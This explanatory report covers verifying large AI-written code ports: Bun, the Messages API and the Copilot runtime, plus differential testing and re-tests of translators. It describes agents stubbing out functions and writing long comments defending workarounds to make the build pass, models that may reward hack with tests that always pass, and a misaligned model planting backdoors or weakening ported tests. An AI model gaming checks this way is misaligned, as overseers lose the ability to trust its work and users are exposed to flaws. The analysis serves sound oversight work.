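# Trusting large-scale AI rewrites of security-critical code when the model may be misaligned

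## What an AI rewrite is, and what trusting one involves

A rewrite replaces existing code with new code meant to behave the same. Programmers call it a refactor if the new code stays in the same language and a port if it moves to another. A rewrite can cover a whole program or only part of it, often a dependency, which is a library that other code relies on. The new library then has to offer the same functions as the old one so that the code around it doesn't need to change. Google's engineers did this in Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with new versions in the programming language Rust.

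AI systems can now rewrite entire codebases in days. Ports of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and of Anthropic's Messages API, through which outside software calls the company's Claude models, are already in production. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, but *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that the prospectus does not define "contribution". Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, and the volume of code limits even their review. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, says nobody has a complete mental picture of its codebase.

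That matters most for security-critical code, where a mistake can give an attacker data or control. Such code includes login checks, encryption, and the parsers that convert untrusted files into data a program can use. It matters even more if the model that wrote the code may have pursued aims that nobody gave it.

### Why people rewrite code that works

Most of the pressure to rewrite code comes from memory errors. In C and C++, the programmer manages memory by hand, and a mistake can make the program read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, or keep using memory it has already released. Attackers exploit these errors to read secrets or run their own commands. Wallach (2026) writes in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems involve memory errors. Wallach, a program manager at DARPA, the US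 military's research agency, also lists a dozen defenses that the industry has tried, from developer training to special hardware.

Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that could make these errors, except in passages the programmer has marked "unsafe". The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), described memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive mitigation for this class of flaw. Google's experience with Android supports that. Vander Stoep gives a historical density of about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, against an estimated 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw, caught before release, in about five million lines, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is far too wide for that uncertainty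 to explain. These figures, however, describe code written by programmers who were trying to get it right.

Rewriting an entire large codebase used to cost too much. Google's *Memory safety* page for the Android Open Source Project called it infeasible to rewrite all of Android's memory-unsafe code, which then made up over 70% of the platform. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. DARPA is funding research to automate the work through a program named TRACTOR, which started work in June 2025 with six teams. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the program aims to translate code automatically with the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer.

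Intel takes part in TRACTOR, and *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) shows how far the price has fallen. The tool it describes ported a command-line program built on the version-control library libgit2, about 112,000 lines of C, into Rust with no unsafe code. It ported one symbol (a function, data structure or global variable) at a time, at an average of 55 cents each. The roughly 4,600 symbols cost about $2,500 in total. At $1,000 a line, the same job would have cost $112 million.

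The two prices are for different things, however. Arvinte and Cornelius had deliberately left the existing tests out of the translation, and the new program compiled but did not behave like the old one. Several commands crashed immediately. One cause was a line that compared the memory addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, so the result was always "different". Both the faulty line and the correct one are memory-safe. A developer working with an AI assistant spent another $6.50 and eight hours getting the official benchmark script to run and one command, `git blame`, to produce exactly the right output. That is cheap, but it is evidence about only that script and that command.

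The remaining motive is performance. Rust runs about as fast as C, unlike many other safe languages, so a port from C need not slow a program down, and a port from a slower language such as Python can speed it up. Anthropic has moved a large codebase from Python to Rust. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026) reports how Katelyn Lesse, who leads the company's platform engineering team, described the move. In her account, engineers designed the checks for whether the result met expectations, while AI agents wrote the components and did much of the detailed verification. When models also do part of the checking, the checks raise the same question of trust as the code.

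### Bugs, vulnerabilities and backdoors

A bug is a flaw that makes code do something its makers did not intend. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. A backdoor is a deliberate, hidden flaw that gives someone access or control the program's owner did not grant. Planting one is a form of sabotage, which means deliberately making work worse or unsafe while it appears sound.

A small C function, adapted from an example of Wallach's, makes the differences concrete. It takes the text that a user typed and returns 1 if the user may enter:

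```c
int check(const char *typed) {
    char copy[8];
    int granted = 0;
    strcpy(copy, typed);
    if (strcmp(copy, "open-now") == 0)
        granted = 1;
    return granted;
}
```

The variable `copy` has room for eight characters, and `strcpy` copies whatever the user typed without checking its length. A longer text runs past the end of `copy` into neighboring memory. If `granted` is stored there, the overflow can change its value from 0, and the function then lets the user in without the password. This bug is also a vulnerability because an attacker can choose what to type.

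Whether `char copy[8]` is a backdoor depends on why somebody wrote it, since a tired programmer and a saboteur could both have typed that line. The owner asked for the fixed password, but an identical comparison would be a backdoor in a product whose owner didn't know about it. Neither the author's intent nor the owner's permission is written in the code.

People who check code therefore look for harmful behavior rather than intent. A reviewer or a tool can determine whether the function above lets anyone in without the password. Checking behavior has the advantage that a method that finds overflows finds them whoever put them there. But accidental bugs occur where programmers are careless, while a saboteur can choose a place that the checks cover badly. A detection rate measured on ordinary bugs is therefore weak evidence about planted ones.

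A port of the function to Rust can be very short:

```rust
fn check(typed: &str) -> bool {
    typed == "open-now"
}
```

The overflow is gone, but the fixed password is still there. The compiler accepts it because a backdoor does not need a memory error. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) makes the general point that memory safety alone does not make code trustworthy. Wallach says much the same about parsers, arguing that one that misreads its input can be dangerous in any language because programs base security decisions on its output.

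Harmful code can get into an AI rewrite in several ways. First, the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and it might sabotage the rewrite with no outsider involved. Second, somebody may have poisoned the training data by adding material that leads the model to write flawed code later, perhaps only in certain circumstances. Third, an outsider may plant an instruction in something the model reads during the rewrite. There are many places to plant one, because the model has to read all of the old code and often its documentation and dependencies too. All three can produce the same faulty line, and a check can catch that line without identifying its origin. Judging how likely misalignment is to cause sabotage with today's models requires evaluating the models themselves.

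### What the old program can settle

An oracle is whatever testers use to decide whether a program's output is right. New code seldom comes with one, so someone has to work out the correct answers by hand or write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. With a rewrite, the old program can serve as the oracle. Testers can feed the same input to both versions and compare the results, as many times as their resources allow, without anyone knowing the right answer beforehand. The old code is also useful when sabotage is a concern, because it usually existed before the model started work and the model had no part in writing it.

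Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, measured how much it helps to test a translation against the original code. In their system, ACTOR, an AI agent translates a C project to Rust, then tests the Rust against the C and repairs any differences. The measurement was independent of the agent because it used 338 test cases the agent never saw. The translations passed 230 of them without the second step and 325 with it. Nearly all of the gain came from SPHINCS+, a digital signature program, which went from 36 passes to 128 out of 128 cases, one for each way of configuring it. Cryptographic code suits this comparison well because its output either matches to the last bit or is wrong. However, the ACTOR agent runs the comparison on its own work, which would do much less to restrain a dishonest translator than it does to help an honest one.

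### What the old program cannot settle

An oracle of this kind cannot distinguish intended behavior from unintended behavior. ACTOR's instructions tell the agent to reproduce the bugs in the C code exactly, and Schesch and Ernst call true correctness unknowable because it depends on what the original programmers intended. Hassnain re-tested published translations and had to count one as defective even though the Rust was right and the C was wrong. A faithful port would also reproduce any backdoor in the old program.

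Some inputs also cause undefined behavior, meaning that the C standard places no requirement on what the program does: it may crash, carry on, or do something different each time. Writing past the end of `copy` is one example. Hassnain notes that on such inputs any result from the Rust is consistent with the C, so a disagreement between them proves nothing. C marks the end of a text with an extra byte, so the password "open-now" takes up nine bytes and overflows the eight-byte space by one. In practice the extra byte will often do no harm and the user gets in. Strictly, however, the old function has no defined input on which it grants access. A Rust port that rejected every password would therefore match it on every input where the C behavior is defined, so someone has to decide what the function was meant to do.

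Comparing outputs also misses timing leaks. Functions like `strcmp` commonly stop at the first character that differs, so a password guess that starts with more correct characters can take slightly longer to reject, and a patient attacker may be able to measure the difference. Two versions of the code can therefore return identical answers while only one leaks the password. Wallach observes that even if all C and C++ code became safe Rust, attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit timing effects inside the processor, would remain.

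Features added during a rewrite can't be compared with the old program, because it doesn't have them. If a port also gains a new option or file format, the addition needs the same scrutiny as any other new code. Omissions are easier to detect, provided somebody tries the missing function. Intel's translation left several file-system operations as empty placeholders, which were discovered when a developer tried to make the program work.

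### Three separate questions

The evidence about AI rewrites answers three questions, and a good answer to one of them can pass for an answer to the others.

Testing shows whether the new code does what the old code did, but only for the inputs tested. A mathematical proof can show this for every input in a stated range, usually in the one-directional form known as refinement.

*Does the new code have the security properties its owner wants?* Comparing the new code with the old program can't answer this, so the owner needs a specification. For the login function, it could be one sentence: return "yes" for the exact password and for nothing else. The Rust version meets this specification, but the C version fails it because of the overflow. A port that reproduced the overflow would do well on the first question and fail this one. Specifications for real software are much harder to write. Wallach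 notes that old codebases often lack good test suites, and asks what "equivalent" even means "if the code is the spec".

*Did the shipped program come from the code that passed the checks?* People run a compiled file, and the checked source must be copied, built and packaged to produce it. Hassnain found a failure at this stage, with no sign of malice. FLOURINE, a research system, tests each translation against the original and rejects those that differ. Hassnain tested 286 files that had been released as successes. Twenty were early attempts that FLOURINE's logs had marked as wrong, and six of those were defective. If a model that may be misaligned can also reach the build and release steps, its owners need an answer to this question that does not depend on the model.

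## Rewrites already in production, and the faults they shipped with

During 2026 several companies put AI-written ports of their own software into production and published accounts of the work. The best documented is the port of Bun, which Claude translated from Zig to Rust in May. GitHub described its port of the Copilot runtime, the program underneath its coding assistant, in September, and Anthropic described its port of the Messages API in November. A backdoor in any of these programs would sit between an AI model and the people relying on it, because Claude Code runs on Bun, customers reach Claude through the Messages API, and the Copilot runtime runs the tools that GitHub's coding agents use.

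The companies that published these accounts own the software and also sell the AI products that rewrote it. Their reports are good evidence about process and cost. They are fairly good evidence about accidental faults, because users complain when something breaks and the engineers then have to explain the fix. They are poor evidence that nobody sabotaged the code, because they include only faults that someone noticed, and a saboteur tries to avoid notice. An owner could write the same report in good faith whether or not the code contained a backdoor.

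### How Claude ported Bun

Jarred Sumner began writing Bun in 2021 in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Besides running JavaScript, Bun includes a web server, a package manager, encrypted connections and parsers for many file formats, so much of it is security-critical. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains the change of language by listing thirteen recent bug fixes, most of them for memory errors and leaks. He discloses at the top of the post that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he and the rest of the Bun team now work there, and that a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 did much of the port.

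The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it by hand. The plan was to translate the code mechanically and leave improvements for later, keeping the old structure so that anyone who understood the Zig would recognize the Rust.

Sumner began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Rust also requires the programmer to make clear how long each piece of data stays in use, which Zig code mostly leaves unstated. Agents therefore traced every field of every data structure through the code and proposed a lifetime for it. Two more agents reviewed each proposal, and the results went into a second reference file. Sumner read both files before any translation started.

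The next step was a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files, described in Anthropic's guide *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*. One agent translated the files according to the rules, another translated them the way a senior Rust engineer would, and a third compared the two versions and wrote new rules from the differences. Sumner caught two critical problems this way, before they could spread to the other files.

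For the full translation, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust for each file, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows, so they did not see the writer's earlier text and reasoning. Sumner argues that an author who is eager to finish is a biased judge of the work, and that this is as true of Claude as of a person. Separate windows are a sensible remedy for that bias, but they do much less about misalignment, because the writer and both reviewers were the same model and would presumably share any aims its training had given it.

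At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once and produced some 1,300 lines a minute. The first attempt at this scale went wrong within two minutes, when agents running version-control commands interfered with each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and restarted. None of the code worked yet when the agents finished translating every file.

A script then compiled each of roughly 100 components and sorted the compiler errors by file. Agents fixed the errors, and two reviewers again checked each component's changes. Many components had circular dependencies, which Rust does not allow between separately compiled components, and removing these dependencies exposed about 16,000 more errors.

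Sumner had asked for all the components to compile, and at this stage Claude took that too literally. Agents replaced functions that would not compile with stubs, which compile but don't do the function's job, and wrote suspiciously long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and reports that both habits stopped within a few hours. The rule targeted the comments, though, so the absence of long comments could not by itself show that the stubs were gone. Tests could show that, but only for the functions they exercised. At least one placeholder value remained in the merged code.

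Once the program compiled, it crashed on startup. Agents worked through the crashes command by command, then turned to the test suite. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI coding closely, calls the suite a crucial enabling factor. It was written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one without translation. Two days after the first full run on Bun's build servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. A day and a half later, every test passed on Linux.

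Sumner merged the port on May 14, 11 days after starting, when the whole test suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made 1,386,826 assertions, or individual checks that a result is correct. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

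No person had read all of the code. Sumner reviewed the port by checking that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and by reading a lot of the Zig and Rust side by side. The schedule was too short to read everything, because the merged change added about a million lines. At two seconds a line, one person would need about fourteen full working weeks to read them once.

### The 19 regressions

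By July the Bun team had fixed all 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. The reviewing agents and the full test suite had missed all of them. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently.

One of them involved an assertion inside the program itself. Programmers put these in code to stop the program if something that should always be true turns out to be false. Simplified, the Zig line and its translation were:

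```zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
```

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The inner function adds a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to refresh a web page while a programmer is editing it, and returns the file's position in those records. The assertion then checks that the position is the expected one.

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates the expression in the parentheses before calling it, and the file is always added. In Rust, the compiler includes a `debug_assert!` check only in debug builds, which developers use to find mistakes. In the release build that users receive, it deletes the entire expression, including the call that adds the file. As a result, the refresh feature worked in debug builds but failed in release builds for some projects using React, a library for building web pages.

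Side-by-side review is poor at catching this kind of fault because the two lines match word for word. A reviewer has to know how each language treats that line and notice that the deleted call had a side effect. Tests on a debug build cannot reveal the fault, so they have to run on the build that users get. The lost call only inconvenienced web developers in this case, but the compiler would also have deleted a security check in that position.

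Sumner explains three other regressions. In one, the Rust function that replaced an old helper stopped the whole program if certain text files ended with a leftover byte. Bun used to ignore that byte. Such a file could have shut down a server that processed text from outsiders. Another regression made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

The last fault came from the surviving placeholder. The Zig program stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, but the port used blocks of 64, with a comment saying that this was a stand-in until a later phase. That cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the new limit and triggered a bug that Claude had copied from the Zig code, which tried to write one place past the end of a list. Rust's built-in checks stopped the program with a crash. The Zig version on Linux and macOS had such checks turned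 off, so it would have written into neighboring memory if a project had reached its higher limit.

All four faults made the list because someone noticed an error message, a crash or a stray letter. Nobody would have complained about a change that gave an intruder access without breaking anything for anyone else.

### What critics made of the port, and the replies

Vaughan (2026), in *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites*, called the port a cautionary tale about what passing tests prove, a month before Sumner's account appeared. Vaughan reports that the port took six days and passed 99.8% of tests, while Sumner reports 11 days and 100%. The more serious criticism was that other programmers had counted 13,365 passages marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes its memory rules, in a program whose owners had changed languages for memory safety.

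Sumner does not dispute the count. The July post gives about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, covering some 27,000 of 780,000 lines, and says 78% of the blocks are a single line long. Many of these lines handle data from the C and C++ libraries that Bun will keep using, so the number cannot fall to zero. Sumner also points out that Zig has no such keyword. Zig's compiler did not enforce Rust's memory rules anywhere in the old program, so nobody could have made the same count for it.

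That fairly answers the claim that the port made Bun less safe, but it is less reassuring about how safe Bun is now. An error in one unsafe line can corrupt data that safe code elsewhere depends on, so the share of unsafe lines understates how much of the program is at risk. The count is also almost irrelevant to sabotage, because a backdoor doesn't need a memory error.

The 19 regressions support Vaughan on the value of passing tests, and the Bun team has in effect conceded the point by adding other checks. Since the merge, it has continuously run a fuzzer, which automatically generates inputs to try to make a parser fail. The parsers have processed 100 billion inputs, and the failures have led to about 15 fixes, which Claude drafts and people review. The team also runs a growing part of the code under Miri, a tool that detects undefined behavior in Rust.

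The team also completed 11 rounds of security review and addressed the findings, though Sumner does not say how many findings there were or how serious they were. The reviewer was Claude Code Security, an Anthropic product, so Anthropic supplied the tools that wrote the code, reviewed it during the port and checked its security afterwards. This arrangement can catch many unintentional mistakes, but it provides little independent evidence about whether the model could be trusted.

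Outsiders can check some of the story because Bun's code and its history are public. kiriz, in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, went through the recorded changes and found, for example, a 175-line program dated May 5 that an agent wrote to sort the codebase into 96 components. Anyone can see what the agents changed and when, and skeptics can search the code with tools that Anthropic did not choose, neither of which outsiders can do with a private codebase.

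### The Messages API and the live service as oracle

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting a Python service to use less computing power per request. Traffic to the API grew about 1,800 times between early 2024 and fall 2026. Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week, but verification took months. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that verification included human review as well as testing. The finished service uses about 70% less processor time per request.

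Anthropic attributes the imbalance to a generator–verifier gap. A sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, and a port with a thorough test suite is similar. A rewrite of a live service can be harder to check than to write, because customers come to depend over the years on quirks that no test covers, and nobody can write a definition of "correct" that includes them all.

A port can pass nearly all of its tests and still respond differently from the old service on most real requests. A test usually checks one feature, but a real request may combine many, and a difference in any of them makes the whole request a mismatch. Suppose each request used 20 features and the port handled each one correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 23% of requests would then match completely. Missing one common quirk of the old service could produce the same result. A mismatch may not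 be serious, but in each one the port behaves in a way nobody chose.

Anthropic treated the old Python service's behavior as correct, including its quirks. Teams of Claude agents found and fixed differences between the Python and Rust versions.

The technique is older than AI coding. Anthropic's post links to a 2016 GitHub article about Scientist, a software library for replacing code that is in use. Scientist runs the old and new code on the same request, gives the user only the old code's result, and records any disagreement. The method works best for operations that only read data, because an operation that saves a file or charges a card would happen twice. Since a language model may answer the same question differently each time, engineers have to compare mainly what the API does around the model, such as which requests it rejects and how it passes the rest on.

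Live traffic is especially useful for testing code from a model that may be misaligned, because the model did not choose the inputs and new ones keep arriving. Once an agent has seen a mismatch and repaired it, that input no longer tests the code independently, but the next day's traffic supplies held-out inputs, which the system writing or repairing the code never saw. However, customers send ordinary requests, so millions of comparisons would agree without revealing a backdoor that responds only to something no customer ever sends.

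Comparing old and new code is simpler when a program should produce exactly the same output every time. Willison reported in February 2026 that developers of the Ladybird web browser had used AI agents to port part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. They guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts and required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. They report no regressions. The port was far smaller than Bun's, and the developers could compare intermediate results, such as the syntax tree for each script, as well as the final output.

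### When the model also ports the tests

Bun's tests did not need translating, but most projects have tests in the same language as the program. These tests often call the program's internal functions, and they are useless after a port to another language unless somebody ports them too. If the model does that, it is rewriting the tests that people will use to judge its work.

Some assertions may become weaker in the port and accept results that the originals would have rejected. For example, the original test might require a service to refuse a certain request with error code 400, while the ported test might accept any error. The ported test would still run, pass and count toward the total. A project can therefore report that its tests pass and that nobody deleted any, while checking less than before.

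An honest model could weaken a test by accident, or because loosening it was the quickest way to make a failure disappear, while a dishonest one could do it to let a flaw through. People can more easily check whether the new test still rejects everything the old one did than work out why the model changed it.

Anthropic's migration guide recommends three precautions. Tests should exercise the program from the outside, so that they can run on both the old and new versions. Separate agents should look for assertions that have become weaker. Finally, the team should run the tests on the original code, where they should pass, and on deliberately broken code, where they should fail. This last step is a simple form of mutation testing, in which people plant small, known errors to measure how many a test suite catches. It is most useful when the model may be misaligned, because it does not depend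 on the model's assessment of its own tests. This holds only if a person or an unrelated tool chooses the errors.

The guide's second example had hardly any inherited tests. Mike Krieger, who co-leads the Anthropic Labs team, used hundreds of agents over a weekend to port an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He ran the whole port three times, discarding the first two results and improving the rules after each. The test ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and counted any difference as a bug. Claude then designed a larger test suite and ran it for four nights, fixing what failed.

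The guide advises teams without a test suite to have Claude build one. The tests still check each result against the old program's output, so Claude cannot simply declare its own work correct. But Claude chooses which cases to test, so a port could match the original on all of them and still differ on a case Claude left out, accidentally or deliberately.

### Replacing a large program in pieces

GitHub moved its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. The runtime manages the assistant's sessions, tools and calls to AI models, and several Microsoft products use it, including the code editor VS Code. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the result at 800,000 lines of production Rust and writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*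 (2026) reports that the port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). An interface that lets JavaScript programs call compiled code connected the new Rust parts to the remaining TypeScript. GitHub used automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

Coding agents wrote most of the Rust, at a cost of roughly $120,000 in model usage fees, or about 15 cents a line before salaries. GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub drove the port, but colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub as saying that a single developer "primarily" completed it.

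Working in pieces gives reviewers smaller changes and makes it easier to see which one caused a failure, but these pieces were still large. If the 128 pull requests carried all of the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović states that no human read all 800,000 lines, so "human review" meant at most that people looked at every pull request, without reading every line. The rest of the team was also adding features to the runtime during those months, so the program the rewrite had to match kept changing.

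Sumner had considered the same incremental approach for Bun but rejected it, expecting the temporary code that joins the old and new parts to be painful to work with and slow to disappear. That code would also need to be checked for security, but a port that arrives all at once gives people no practical chance to examine one part before the next one lands.

Google's replacement for giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, was much narrower. Giflib is a typical parser of untrusted files, and Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the AI-assisted rewrite in Rust as a way to remove memory-safety vulnerabilities. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version is compatible with the old one and just as fast. Google tested the rewrite with differential fuzzing, which automatically generates inputs and looks for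 any on which the two versions disagree. An image decoder suits this method because it takes one kind of file and its output is easy to compare. InfoQ's article still concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight.

### An outside audit of a rewrite by people

Faults in an AI port may come from the AI or from the rewriting itself. A large port written mostly by people helps to separate the two. The core utilities, or coreutils, are the basic commands of a Linux system, such as `cp` for copying files and `rm` for deleting them. The GNU project's traditional version is in C. The uutils project rewrote the commands in Rust, and Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, made the Rust versions its default in release 25.10.

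Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, then hired the security firm Zellic to audit rust-coreutils. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that Zellic found 73 issues in the most security-sensitive commands between December 2025 and January 2026, and 40 more in the rest in February and March, for a total of 113. Zellic also submitted 30 pull requests with mitigations. The audit report's summary, quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, rates seven of the first 73 issues as critical. According to Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, 44 of the 113 received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security vulnerabilities.

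Rust's compiler had accepted all of this code. Arthur notes in *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* that neither its memory checks nor the usual automatic code checkers caught any of the 44 vulnerabilities, and that auditors found most of them by reading the code. Many file commands are prone to a fault called a race condition, in which a program checks that a file is safe to use, but an attacker replaces the file with a link to something else before the program uses it. The check and the use are each correct on their own, and neither breaks a memory rule.

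One of the 44 shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. The Rust commands contained protection against this attack, but the code enabled it only on Linux, so it was missing on macOS and FreeBSD. Someone who tested the commands only on Linux would have found the protection working. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35362* (2026) rates the problem as low, at 3.6 out of 10.

Bun's 19 and Zellic's 113 measure different things. Bun's figure counts breakages that somebody noticed, while Zellic's counts weaknesses found by a paid outside search, some of which may never have troubled an ordinary user. The two programs also differ in size and purpose, so the figures don't show that people port code worse than Claude does. The audit does show that honest, mostly human authors can rewrite a program in a memory-safe language and ship it as the default in a major operating system, with dozens of vulnerabilities remaining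 until the first systematic outside search. A saboteur's flaw could therefore be hard to pick out among the many accidental ones. Sumner's post reports no comparable search of Bun by an outside firm.

### Staged release and rollback

After the audit, Canonical kept the Rust commands as the default in Ubuntu 26.04 but went back to the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`. Funk reports that race conditions were the reason, and criticizes Canonical for stressing in bold type that "the vast majority of issues" had been resolved. Canonical could go back because GNU still maintained the C programs and users could switch one command without changing the others. An owner who deletes the old code, or doesn't keep it up to date, loses that option.

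Companies also limit the damage from a bad port by releasing it in stages. For Sumner, merging the Rust version of Bun committed the project to it but did not clear it for release. The port first went into "canary" builds, for users willing to try unfinished software. Claude Code adopted it on June 17, about a month after the merge, and Sumner writes that startup got 10% faster on Linux but otherwise hardly anyone noticed. In early July the latest numbered release of Bun was still the Zig version. Users of GitHub's new Copilot runtime likewise had to opt in to running it inside the host program, which is faster.

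Anthropic's migration guide says that now "the worst case scenario is you delete the branch and try again". This is true of a failed port that nobody has shipped. After release, the outcome depends on how soon someone notices a fault. Releasing in stages works very well against crashes and broken features, because the first users report them while most people still have the old version. A backdoor that stays inactive until someone uses it would go unreported at every stage. Once an attacker had used it to copy passwords or private keys, restoring the old program would remove the backdoor, but the owner would still have to replace every secret the attacker might have taken.

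## Differential testing, and what independent re-tests found

Differential testing means running the old program and the new one on the same inputs and comparing what they do. Anyone who has both programs can search for faults this way without waiting for users to report them, without help from the model that wrote the new code, and with inputs that model never saw. Most published success rates for AI translation also come from running the new code on test inputs, so they are only as reliable as those tests. An independent re-test of eleven research translators found faulty code in the released translations from every one, and most of that code had passed the developers' own checks.

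### How the test works

The tester first compiles both programs. The build settings can determine the result, as they did for Bun's lost function call. Schesch and Ernst describe a C program whose operations were all inside assertions. A normal release build deletes assertions, so ACTOR produced an empty translation, which failed the tests. A program with build options needs testing under each of them. When Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR's instructions in a different agent program, 12 of the 128 configurations of SPHINCS+ failed because the Rust code copied only part of the data, in some cases 16 of 32 bytes.

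Next, the tester needs a harness, a small program that gives both versions the same input and collects the results. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) automatically generated harnesses for 50 C files, 30 of them unpublished automotive code. Each harness turns raw bytes from a fuzzer into arguments of the right types, calls the C function and its Rust counterpart, and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, or if only the Rust function crashes, the system sends the failure back to the language model for repair. If a time limit passes without a difference, the translation counts as a success. Weiss and colleagues call this a strong indication of equivalence for small functions, but not a proof.

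The harness should compare every output, because a function can return the right number and still write the wrong file. Hassnain's re-test compared return values, printed text, error messages, exit codes and written files. Some of the translators' own checks covered much less. C2SaferRust's version of `head`, a command that prints the beginning of a file, lost 4,095 bytes of the file used in its acceptance test. The test missed this because it compared only the exit code and error message, not the printed text. RustMap's version of the compression program bzip2 put 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every output file, and the ordinary bzip2 program rejects those files. The translation passed RustMap's check because the check first ran the output through a tool that recovers damaged files.

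The tester then discards differences on inputs where the C code has undefined behavior, and traces each remaining difference to its cause. One mistake can make thousands of outputs wrong, so the number of differing outputs depends heavily on which inputs the tester chose. Hassnain counted each faulty mechanism once, however many inputs exposed it, and confirmed it in the Rust source.

### Where the inputs come from

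The simplest source of inputs is chance. If a fault shows on a share *p* of inputs, one randomly chosen input misses it with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *N* independent inputs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

If an ordinary bug affects one input in 1,000, a thousand random tests have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing it, and five thousand have about a 0.7% chance. Random testing is therefore very good at finding common faults, and running thousands of tests takes little compute.

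The formula holds only if *p* is measured over the same range of inputs that the tester draws from. Syzygy, another research translator, produced a Rust version of the compression program Zopfli, and its makers reported that it passed a million random inputs between 10 and 10 million characters long. When Hassnain tried an empty input, the C version wrote a valid final block, but the Rust version wrote nothing. No input of at least 10 characters triggers this fault, so *p* was zero in the tested range, and a billion more tests of the same kind would also have missed it.

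Testers therefore add inputs at the edges of what a program accepts. Hassnain's scripts tried the smallest and largest numbers a function could take, powers of two and their neighbors, and files that were empty, very large or not text.

Random bytes are also a poor way to test a parser, which usually rejects them at its first check. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets further by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. It starts from a few sample files, changes them at random, and keeps any changed file that reaches new code. It then repeats the process with the files it has kept. After many rounds, the collection exercises much of the program, even though nobody has described the file format to the fuzzer. Weiss and colleagues used libFuzzer, which is built into the Clang compiler. Fuzzing one program alone mainly finds crashes, but differential fuzzing can also find wrong answers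 because the old program supplies the correct output for comparison.

In property-based testing, a person writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. For a rewrite, the obvious rule is that both versions give the same answer. Other rules can be checked without the old program. For example, decompressing a compressed file should return the original, and a login function should refuse every text except the password. These rules can expose a flaw copied from the old code, which comparing the two versions cannot.

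The rule and the test still have to be good. Intel's translator has a model write functions that convert data between C's layout and Rust's, and a test to check that the data is unchanged after a round trip. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that the model may "reward hack", satisfying the test without doing the work, by writing converters that do nothing useful or tests that always pass.

### The re-test of eleven translators

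Hassnain searched for every C-to-Rust translator that used a language model, had a reported success rate from an automatic check, and was public by the end of October 2026, and found 34. For eleven of them, both the original C and the translated Rust were available in a form that others could run. Hassnain re-tested all eleven, generating almost all of the inputs with fixed scripts and none with a language model.

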